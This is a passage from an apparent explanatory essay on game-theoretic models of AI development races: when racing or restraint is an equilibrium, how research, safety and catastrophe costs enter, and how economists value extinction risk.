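| If the country holds back | Threshold when D is 100 | Threshold when D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an AGI that is 79% likely to be aligned | 0 | Below 0 |
| The rival deploys one that is 80% likely to be aligned | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The rival deploys one that is 81% likely to be aligned | 3.1 | 17 |
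| The rival deploys one that is 85% likely to be aligned | 9.4 | 80 |
| Nobody deploys | 29 | 279 |

The cancellation is exact only in the second row. A one-percentage-point difference in safety doubles the threshold when D is 100 and multiplies it by 11 when D is 1,000. Smaller differences matter as the catastrophe gets larger, so the result is most fragile in the extreme cases Tan intends it for.

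In the top row, D has the opposite effect. A country that thinks it is one point safer than its rival will deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and notes that several heads of AI companies have justified their own participation this way. If both sides believe they are the safer one, a larger catastrophe speeds up the race, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

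The bottom row again shows the break-even value. Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike keeps the peace, and the worse a war would be, the higher the threshold for a first strike.

Tan's payoffs produce several of the game types described earlier, depending on V and D. Suppose that each country can either deploy or wait, that both get zero if both wait, and that each has an even chance of leading if both try to deploy. When D is 100, the game is harmony if V is below 1.6, a coordination game from 1.6 to 29, a prisoner's dilemma from 29 to about 51, and a deadlock above that. The suicide region is therefore a coordination game. At a V of 40, raising D from 100 to 1,000 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, as a larger catastrophe does in the one-shot models.

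### How Tan's result fits with RAND's

In RAND's model, by Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the shared harm is large enough. Tan attributes the difference between this result and his own to timing. He reads RAND's model as describing countries that have not started racing and can still choose to cooperate, while his own describes a race in progress, in which each country assumes the other will accelerate.

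In both RAND's model and Tan's, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating, however great the harm. Tan leaves out the case where the rival would hold back. But a country that is developing AGI quickly may still stop before deploying it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution. If a country knows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can again consider whether deployment is worth the risk.

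A better argument for Tan's conclusion comes from the older economics of preemption that he builds on. Suppose both countries are waiting, D is 100, and the value of AGI is certain to keep growing. Once V passes 29, deploying is worthwhile even against a rival that waits. A country that comes second at that point can expect about −18, so it is better off deploying slightly earlier at a small loss. Its rival can work this out too and will want to deploy earlier still. The same reasoning repeats at lower and lower values of V until V reaches 1.6, where leading is no better than following.

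This argument holds only if deployment is a single step that ends the game before the rival can respond, as Tan assumes. If a country instead pulled ahead gradually, and its rival could see this and speed up, the country would gain much less by moving first.

### Firms that watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh study such a gradual race. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). They can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety research and public institutions improve at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Their progress sets a rising safety threshold, the level of capability the world can handle at that moment.

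Disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm.

Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's profit at a smaller rate, β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

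"Pacing" here means developing exactly as fast as safety improves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. The results depend on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard rate that would give a race starting at the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
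|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing. Firms that start level on the safety threshold cannot keep pacing. |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing. Always racing is no longer an equilibrium. |

So the race has a regime where nobody will hold back, one where the firms must coordinate, and one where perpetual racing breaks down.

### Deriving the lower cutoff

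Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, there is no danger and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). A profit stream that grows at a constant rate and is discounted at r is worth current annual profit divided by the difference between r and the growth rate, so pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current annual profit.

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but may end at any moment. A constant hazard h reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing forever is therefore worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h). Pacing is at least as good as racing if

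h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and the left side is the danger that they avoid.

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Dividing the first three by ten only changes the units and lets us read them as annual rates. A firm's own racing then adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's racing takes away 10%, and the discount rate is 30%. Pacing forever is worth 4 years of current profit. Racing forever is worth 4.3 years at a hazard of 3% a year, 4 years at 5%, which is the lower cutoff, and 3.4 years at 9%.

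In a one-shot game, each firm is tempted to race alone while its rival holds back, and that temptation creates a prisoner's dilemma. Here, the temptation disappears because the rival sees any acceleration at once and can match it. A firm that breaks away from a level position ends up in a race with no lasting lead, so the relevant comparison is between pacing and a race that both firms have joined.

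Below the cutoff, however, no promise or threat can sustain pacing. A firm that starts level with its rival and races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger whatever the rival does. Its profits are at least as high as in a mutual race, because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. By racing, each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a mutual race, which below the cutoff is more than it would get from pacing.

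### Deriving the upper cutoff

Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, on the safety threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader races, its profits grow at rate α − β and it faces the hazard h. If it paces for a while, its profits grow at rate gα − β and it is safe. Because the rival's effect, β, is the same in both cases, the leader only has to compare h with the growth it loses by pacing, (1 − g)α, which is 10% a year in the example. If h is greater, the leader slows down even though its rival will not.

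The leader can do this because it alone determines the danger. As long as the rival is behind the safety threshold, the rival's racing puts nobody at risk. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that holds back leaves the dangerous decision to its rival.

Between 5% and 10%, the firms face the same trust problem as in a one-shot coordination game. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the effective hazard is equivalent to 9% a year, a leader that paces until its racing rival catches up gets 3.40 years of profit, slightly less than the 3.45 it would get by racing straight away.

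Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not choose it. If they are already far above the safety threshold, a pause would remain dangerous until safety caught up, so they may prefer to keep racing. With a constant hazard of 9% in the annual example, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months, and would otherwise race forever. A slowdown can therefore be feasible in the model if it starts early, but not if it starts a few years later.

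Faster safety progress helps, because pacing then gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%.

### Adding a catastrophe cost

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no separate catastrophe cost. Firms consider the future profits they would lose in a disaster but ignore everyone else's losses, so their behaviour depends on how likely a disaster is, not on how much it would harm others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also counted some of the harm to society.

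A small extension shows how much easier. Suppose a disaster costs a firm an additional amount equal to m times what it would be worth at that moment if it were pacing. Both firms then prefer pacing to racing when the hazard is above

(1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + m).

In the annual example, the cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5% if the additional loss equals the value of the firm, and to 0.5% if the loss is nine times that value. So a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier here. A chief executive who cares about staying alive as well as about the company's profits should accept a slowdown at a much lower hazard than one who cares only about profits.

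### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies often have internal models more advanced than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting each firm hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deploying them. A firm can then stop pacing and race in secret. By the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now racing at full speed. The cheating firm earns higher profits from that lead until a catastrophe occurs.

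A longer lag allows a larger lead, so pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. For the annual example with a constant hazard, the formulas give the following limits.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most just above the lower cutoff, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small lead can make racing the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. They assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until its maker deploys it. If internal models can already cause a disaster, racing in secret is riskier for the cheater too, and the limits would be different.

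Slow detection is more harmful in a companion model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop. It also assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm at the frontier wants to stop when the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If each firm immediately detects when the other stops, this condition limits how far they will advance.

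In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances, and the limit is a technology level of about 3.5. Doubling the hazard at every level lowers the limit to 1.7. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, the limit falls to 1.0, because they can no longer gain market share by advancing further.

If detection is slow enough, however, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes, and disaster is then certain. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. During the detection delay, its position is much like that of the follower in Tan's model.

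Trust also matters if each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is low, ruin is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop immediately or race to ruin. Better monitoring can backfire here because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, though very fast detection removes this problem.

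### How many firms it takes

The models so far have two players, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow any number of firms. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but delays AGI.

When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out of the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

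Achieving AGI has a negative expected value when the probability of catastrophe is above q* = W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 4% with one firm and rises by 2 percentage points with each additional firm. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10%, and the market reaches it with four firms. If a catastrophe is 19 times as bad, q* is 5%, and two firms are enough to exceed it. With these fixed probabilities, a larger catastrophe lowers the number of firms needed to reach the threshold, but it doesn't give any firm a reason to leave.

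In the full model, firms can also respond by spending more on safety, which changes the probabilities. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Leaving the race may be pointless for a firm that could make it safer by staying.

Giving each firm more computing power or other resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms put some of them into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

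An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), found that more competitors can reduce risk. In its model, players choose how loosely to restrict their technology, and the loosest choice determines the probability of catastrophe. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, but with many rivals a little extra strength is less likely to decide who wins. Suppose the gap in payoff between losing and catastrophe is 9 times the gap between winning and losing, and a player's odds of winning are proportional to its strength. Two players can then stay restrained only if loosening by 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.026%, while for ten players a cut of 0.010% is enough.

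In Polborn's model, restrictions reduce only a firm's competitive strength, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms must use limited resources for safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each lab races harder when there are more labs, since each bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds.

In Polborn's model, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, however large the loss from a catastrophe, because a player that tightens its restrictions alone gets weaker without making anyone safer. But if everyone is equally restrained, a player that loosens its restrictions raises the risk for everyone, including itself, so the loss counts against loosening. If that loss rises from 9 to 99 times the prize, the 0.026% falls to 0.0025%, so restraint is stable in many more situations.

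### What one player's restraint changes

Tan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach different results mainly because they assume different things about how much one player can reduce the total chance of catastrophe by holding back. This reduction, a, includes the effect of how rivals respond. Holding back reduces the player's expected loss from catastrophe by aD, which the player must weigh against what it would gain by racing.

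Tan sets a to zero, so D has no effect, however large it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that keeps pacing can keep its rival pacing too, so a covers the whole danger of a mutual race. If the rival races regardless, a is smaller, though a leader can still reduce the danger while the rival is behind. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a is too small to make a firm leave the market, but a firm can still reduce the risk by committing to more safety, partly because of how its rivals respond.

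In Tan's example, with V at 10 and the loss from a catastrophe, D, at 100, a country does better by holding back if this lowers the total chance of catastrophe by more than about 5.3 percentage points. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.5 points. To tell whether a larger catastrophe would slow the actual race, we would therefore need to know how quickly rivals can see a slowdown, whether they would copy it, and how much safer the extra time would make them.

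## How research and safety costs enter the models

The catastrophe cost cancels out of Tan's deployment threshold, which leaves the investment K as the only cost in it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing to develop AI. Race models disagree about what racing and caution cost partly because "cost" can mean four different things:

- Research cost, K, is the money a developer must spend to take part in the race. It discourages racing.
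- Safety spending is the money a developer uses to make its AI safer. It discourages caution.
- Lost speed is the progress a developer gives up by being careful, which makes it less likely to finish first. It discourages caution, and more strongly when the prize gap is large.
- Lost interim income is what a slower developer fails to earn from its products before the race ends. It usually discourages caution too, but a model can also assume that the careful developer earns more.

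In many of the models, lost speed is the only cost. Roussel and colleagues, for example, describe safety as a tax on capability, and the states in their model never pay for research. Two models include a wider range of costs. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power for both research and safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines safety spending, speed and interim income.

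| Model | Research cost | Safety spending | Lost speed | Lost interim income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | No | No | No | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Abraham and colleagues, one-shot | No | No | Yes | No |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tan | Yes | No | No | No |
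| Fudenberg and Koh | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gan | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes, per unit of computing power | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Han and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Adding a research cost to the simplest model

The simplest race model, from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has no costs except the catastrophe. Suppose each player must also pay K to build. Let the prize W be 10, the catastrophe cost D be 90 and the catastrophe probability q be 1%. The loser gets 0, so losing the race is no worse than nobody building.

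A player that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 − K, or 9 − K. If the rival is already building, joining in gives the player an even chance of the prize and leaves the risk unchanged, so it adds 0.99 × 5 − K, or 4.95 − K, to the player's expected payoff.

| K | Value of building alone | Gain from joining a rival | Who builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.95 | Both |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | Both |
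| 7 | 2 | −2.05 | Only one |
| 10 | −1 | −5.05 | Neither |

As K rises, the game changes through four types. Below 4.05 it is a deadlock, because each player expects to gain from a race even when both are in it. Between 4.05 and 4.95 it is a prisoner's dilemma. At a K of 4.5, for example, both build and each expects −0.45, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Between 4.95 and 9 it is chicken, because a player expects to gain by building only if the other holds back, and above 9 it is harmony.

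A K of 7 is less than a tenth of the catastrophe cost, yet it removes one of the two racers. What matters is its size relative to the prize. With a research cost, the threshold q* becomes

q* = (W − K)/(W + D).

A K of 0.1, or 1% of the prize, lowers q* only from 10% to 9.9%, while a K of 7 lowers it to 3%. So a modeller can usually ignore research costs if they are trivial compared with the prize, but not just because they are trivial compared with extinction. If a race is already very close to a threshold, even a small cost could change the outcome.

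High research costs reduce the number of players in a race only if the players can tolerate losing. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the original post assumed, joining a rival in the race adds 9.9 − K to a player's payoff instead of 4.95 − K. Both players then build at a K of 7, and a game of chicken never occurs.

### Money already spent

K should include only money that a player can still avoid spending. Suppose that K is 10, so neither player would enter, but each has already spent 6 of it and cannot get the money back, leaving 4 to pay. Building alone is now worth 5 more than stopping, and building alongside a rival is worth 0.95 more, so both finish. A cost high enough to prevent a race from starting may not stop it once the players have spent part of that cost.

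Costs that continue throughout the race are different, because slowing down saves money. Fudenberg and Koh assume "no direct cost of development", and their companion model, *Racing to Ruin*, also gives firms profits but no development costs. In the first model's annual example, two level firms prefer pacing to racing once the hazard of a race exceeds 5% a year. Suppose research costs 20% of profit at full speed and 10% at the half speed that pacing requires. Pacing forever is then worth 3.6 years of current profit, measured before research costs, and racing is worth less once the hazard exceeds about 2.2% a year. If full-speed research cost a third of profit, the firms would prefer pacing even with no hazard.

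Jensen and colleagues studied a running cost of this kind. In their model, each player buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. A player's expected payoff is its chance of a safe win, minus the expected loss from a disaster, minus its spending on computing power. Players cannot enter or leave the race, so a higher price for computing power affects only how they develop AI.

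Expensive computing power may lead players to cut back on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a player doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ, where α and β describe how well safety and performance, respectively, respond to extra computing power. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both amounts improves the odds by 19% when θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5, because the extra capability then creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

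A higher price makes players buy less computing power, so it increases safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues chose their formula for safety by analogy with how performance grows with computing power, and they note that there is far less research on how safety grows.

They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the race safe, because a developer whose rivals can no longer compete can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy can make the race less safe.

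### Safety costs in an evolutionary race

Han and colleagues modelled a race of many small steps. Two developers compete over W rounds, where W now stands for the number of rounds and not for the prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. The model has these parameters:

- b is the income available in each round from intermediate AI products, which the developers share in proportion to their speed.
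- c is the cost of taking precautions in one round.
- s is the speed of an unsafe developer, compared with 1 for a safe one. An unsafe developer therefore finishes in W/s rounds.
- B is the prize for finishing first, which developers split if they tie.
- q is the probability that a developer that is always unsafe suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

The model also includes a chance that someone discovers a developer's unsafe behaviour, in which case it loses its income for that round.

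Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models developers as a population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best replies. When two strategies compete, one spreads if it is more likely to take over a population using the other than the reverse. In a large population, this is the same as being the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to use either strategy.

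If the prize per round, B/W, is so large that b and c hardly matter, the average payoffs per round are as follows. The examples use a B/W of 100, a speed of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 50%.

| Player and rival | Payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | B/(2W) | 50 |
| Safe player, unsafe rival | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe player, safe rival | (1 − q)sB/W | 75 |
| Both unsafe | (1 − q)sB/(2W) | 37.5 |

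Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if 1 is greater than (1 − q)s, which means

q > 1 − 1/s.

To find out when safety spreads, we add up each strategy's payoffs against the two kinds of rival. A safe player gets 1/2 + 0 in units of B/W, and an unsafe player gets (1 − q)(s + s/2). Safety has the larger total if

q > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and leaves the players better off. Above 78%, safe play spreads without regulation. Between the two, both players would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play still spreads, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range.

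In terms of best replies, the game is a deadlock up to 33%, a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%, and a coordination game above 67%. At the top of the band, from 67% to 78%, safe players therefore have no reason to switch, but a population that starts out unsafe is likely to stay unsafe.

Adding competitors widens the band by raising its upper threshold, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. With five teams, safety spreads only when the risk exceeds 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

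### When the safety cost matters

Neither b nor c appears in these thresholds. To check how quickly they drop out, we can put Han and colleagues' values, b = 4 and c = 1, into the full formulas, keeping the speed at 1.5 and assuming that nobody detects unsafe behaviour.

| Prize per round | Both do better if safe when risk exceeds | Safety spreads when risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.8% | 77.5% |
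| 10 | 36.8% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.01 | 49.9% | 63.7% |

When the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize per round is 100 and the thresholds are within half a percentage point of the simple formulas. Doubling the safety cost from 1 to 2 then raises the lower threshold only to about 35%. In a race of a million rounds, where the prize per round is 0.01, the same change raises the lower threshold from 50% to nearly 100%, because two safe developers would spend all their income on precautions.

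The safety cost can be ignored in the short race only because Han and colleagues made it small. If precautions cost 10 in each round, a tenth of the prize per round, the band moves from 34–78% to 45–85%. The effect of the safety cost, like that of the research cost, depends on its size relative to the prize.

The effect of detection also depends on the length of the race. A developer caught cutting corners loses one round's income but can still win the prize, so detection has almost no effect in a short race. In the million-round race, a 50% chance of detection in each round is enough for safety to spread at any level of disaster risk.

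Han and colleagues also include a player that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a very long race without detection, this strategy beats constant recklessness once the risk exceeds c/b, or 25%, even though two reckless players would do better than two safe ones at any risk below 50%. They conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else.

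In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on networks where each developer competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe behaviour became less common in almost all conditions when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. They tried many values for speed, disaster risk and detection, but kept b at 4, c at 1 and B at 10,000.

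### What a disaster costs in this model

In Han and colleagues' main model, a disaster takes away only the unsafe player's winnings, so the worst outcome for that player is zero. The race in the experiment *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) works the same way. This assumption fits a company ruined by its own failed product, but not an AI that kills people who never took part in the race.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also wipes out the safe player's earnings, and found the same thresholds for short races. This result offers limited reassurance, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and so has almost nothing left to lose.

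The thresholds change a great deal if a disaster costs both players something they had before the race. Suppose that it costs each of them D, in addition to any lost winnings, and that it is equally likely whether one player is unsafe or both are. The thresholds become

q > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 2D/B) and q > (3 − 1/s)/(3 + 2D/B).

If D is 9 times the prize, the band falls from 33–78% to about 2–11%. A disaster risk of 15% is below the first band and above the second, so the original model implies that developers should be allowed to race, while the extended model predicts that safety will spread by itself.

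The lower threshold also depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs over the rounds played, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time count as 1.5 times as large. That makes sense for a company that can go straight on to another race. But if AGI can be won only once and its value does not depend on when it arrives, the total prize matters instead, and two unsafe players share the same prize as two safe ones with an added risk of losing it. In a short race, the players are then better off safe at any risk above zero, and safety spreads when the risk is above 67%, whatever the speed advantage.

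### Interim returns in RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues added interim income to their one-shot model for RAND. The countries choose a pace in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and they collect interim returns and play again. If it does arrive, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, where A and B are the payoffs to the first and second mover, c is the shared cost of acceleration, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one.

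Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps it. On average there are n = p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. Let C be a country's return per round when both stay at the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If its rival stays at the baseline, a country can expect

- (A + B)/2 + nC from staying there too, and
- (1 − x)A + xB − c + nF from accelerating.

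Restraint is an equilibrium if the first is larger, which means

n(C − F) > (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The right side is the temptation to accelerate in the one-shot game. With A at 100, B at 40, x at 0.3 and c at 5, it is 12 − 5, or 7, so that game is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 0.9, there are 9 interim rounds on average, and restraint is stable when the baseline pace earns at least 0.78 more per round than accelerating alone. If C is 3 and F is 2, for instance, staying at the baseline is worth 97 and accelerating is worth 95, so the countries hold back even though the prize gap outweighs the risk.

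If AGI were likely to arrive sooner, the interim returns would matter less. If p were 0.5, there would be only one interim round on average, and the baseline pace would have to earn 7 more in that round.

It is far from clear that restraint earns more in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. If accelerating alone earned 1 more per round instead of 1 less, interim income would make the race harder to stop, because restraint would require a shared cost above 21, compared with 12 in the one-shot game.

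Slowing down might also earn a lab money by freeing computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If it halved its research, it could serve customers with 70%. Gan leaves this income out of the labs' payoffs to isolate the incentive to develop faster. Whether the extra capacity would earn more than the lab would lose by having an older product depends on the AI market and could differ between companies.

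### Restraint through retaliation

Abraham and colleagues also considered countries that respond to each other. Both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Let G be each country's interim return when both accelerate. Restraint is then stable if

c + n(C − G) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − G).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from a single round's head start. The head start is worth little if AGI probably won't arrive in that round. With the same numbers as before, the head start is worth 12 in the one-shot game but 1.2 here.

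Suppose C and G are both 3 and F is 4, so accelerating alone is the most profitable choice in every round. Countries would then race if they could not react to each other. If they can retaliate, keeping to the baseline is worth 97 and cheating is worth about 94, so restraint is the better choice.

Abraham and colleagues emphasise the case in which mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration. But even if all interim returns were zero, restraint would still be stable for any shared cost above 1.2, a tenth of the one-shot threshold. Restraint is stable mainly because each country would retaliate, which requires it to notice within one round that the other has accelerated.

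Interim returns can still make the arrangement fail. If both countries earned 4 per round by accelerating together, cheating would be worth about 102, and the threat of a permanent race would no longer deter either country. This could happen if AI revenue boomed and earning it required rapid development.

Another assumption is that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each round, whatever pace the countries choose. If they cannot retaliate and a country earns 3 per round at either pace, accelerating alone is worth 104, compared with 97 for restraint. But if accelerating shortened the average wait from 9 interim rounds to 4, it would be worth only 89, because the country would lose five rounds of income. A government might value getting the benefits of AGI sooner, but the model does not discount later payoffs, so an earlier arrival does not make those benefits worth more.

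## Economic valuations of extinction

In the models so far, the modeller chooses the catastrophe cost, D. Economists have a standard way to put a money value on a risk of death, which governments use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. This method gives a first estimate of how bad extinction would be compared with the prize for winning.

### The price of a small risk

The standard measure is the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million.

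Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or by observing the choices people make, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* US agencies rely mainly on wages. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death pays $1,420 more per year than a similar job without that risk, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

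That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives $14.1 million for the US health department, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The EPA has adjusted its own figure for inflation and income but has not updated it with new research since 1997, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*.

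### From small risks to extinction

The United States has about 330 million people. At $14.2 million each, the loss of all of them would total about $4.7 quadrillion. That is about 167 years of US output, based on the GDP per person of about $85,000 used by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* The health department's range of values per life gives a total of $2.2 quadrillion to $7.1 quadrillion.

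This calculation applies the evidence to far larger risks than it covers. EPA rules typically reduce people's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the agency warns that its figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. At $14.2 million per statistical life, avoiding a 0.01% risk of death is worth $1,420 to the average person, which many people could pay. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth $142,000, well over a year's GDP per person, and avoiding certain death is worth $14.2 million, which very few people have.

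People therefore can't pay as much as the multiplied figure to avoid a large risk. But they might demand far more than that to accept the risk, since no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. Racing to build AI means accepting a risk in return for a prize, so $4.7 quadrillion is more likely to be too low than too high.

The method works better for small changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 1 in 1,800, which is close to the risks that agencies already value. Counting only American lives, at $7 million each and with heavy discounting, they put the benefit at $646 billion and the cost at less than $400 billion.

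A player in a race model also weighs a change in risk, the amount a by which holding back lowers the total chance of catastrophe. If a is 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss avoided, aD, is about $4.7 trillion for US citizens, and the wage studies are a reasonable guide. If a is 10 points, aD is about $470 trillion, or 17 years of GDP, and no wage study covers a risk that large.

### Growth against survival

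To deal with large risks, Jones assumed a formula for well-being. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of use then costs δ × v and gains g, so the planner should continue until

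v = g/δ.

If a life is worth $10 million and has 40 years remaining, each year is worth $250,000. Jones put consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. He set the growth rate g at 10%, five times the usual US rate, and tried 1% and 2% for δ, values he described as "completely made up".

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. The planner should never switch the AI on, because v is already above that, at 6. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

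With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 requires a 55-fold increase in consumption, since e⁴ is about 55. If consumption grows 10% a year, this takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction over that period.

Many economists assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than under logarithmic utility. A risk-aversion parameter, γ, describes how fast, and it equals 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit no matter how rich people become, and v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%. That rise takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the planner should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

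We cannot use studies of small risks to determine which formula is right, because the formulas give nearly the same results when risks are small. The following table shows the permanent rise in consumption that would compensate someone for a one-time risk of death under each formula, if v is 6 and consumption would otherwise stay constant.

| Risk of death | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
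| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | No rise is enough |
| 20% | 348% | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

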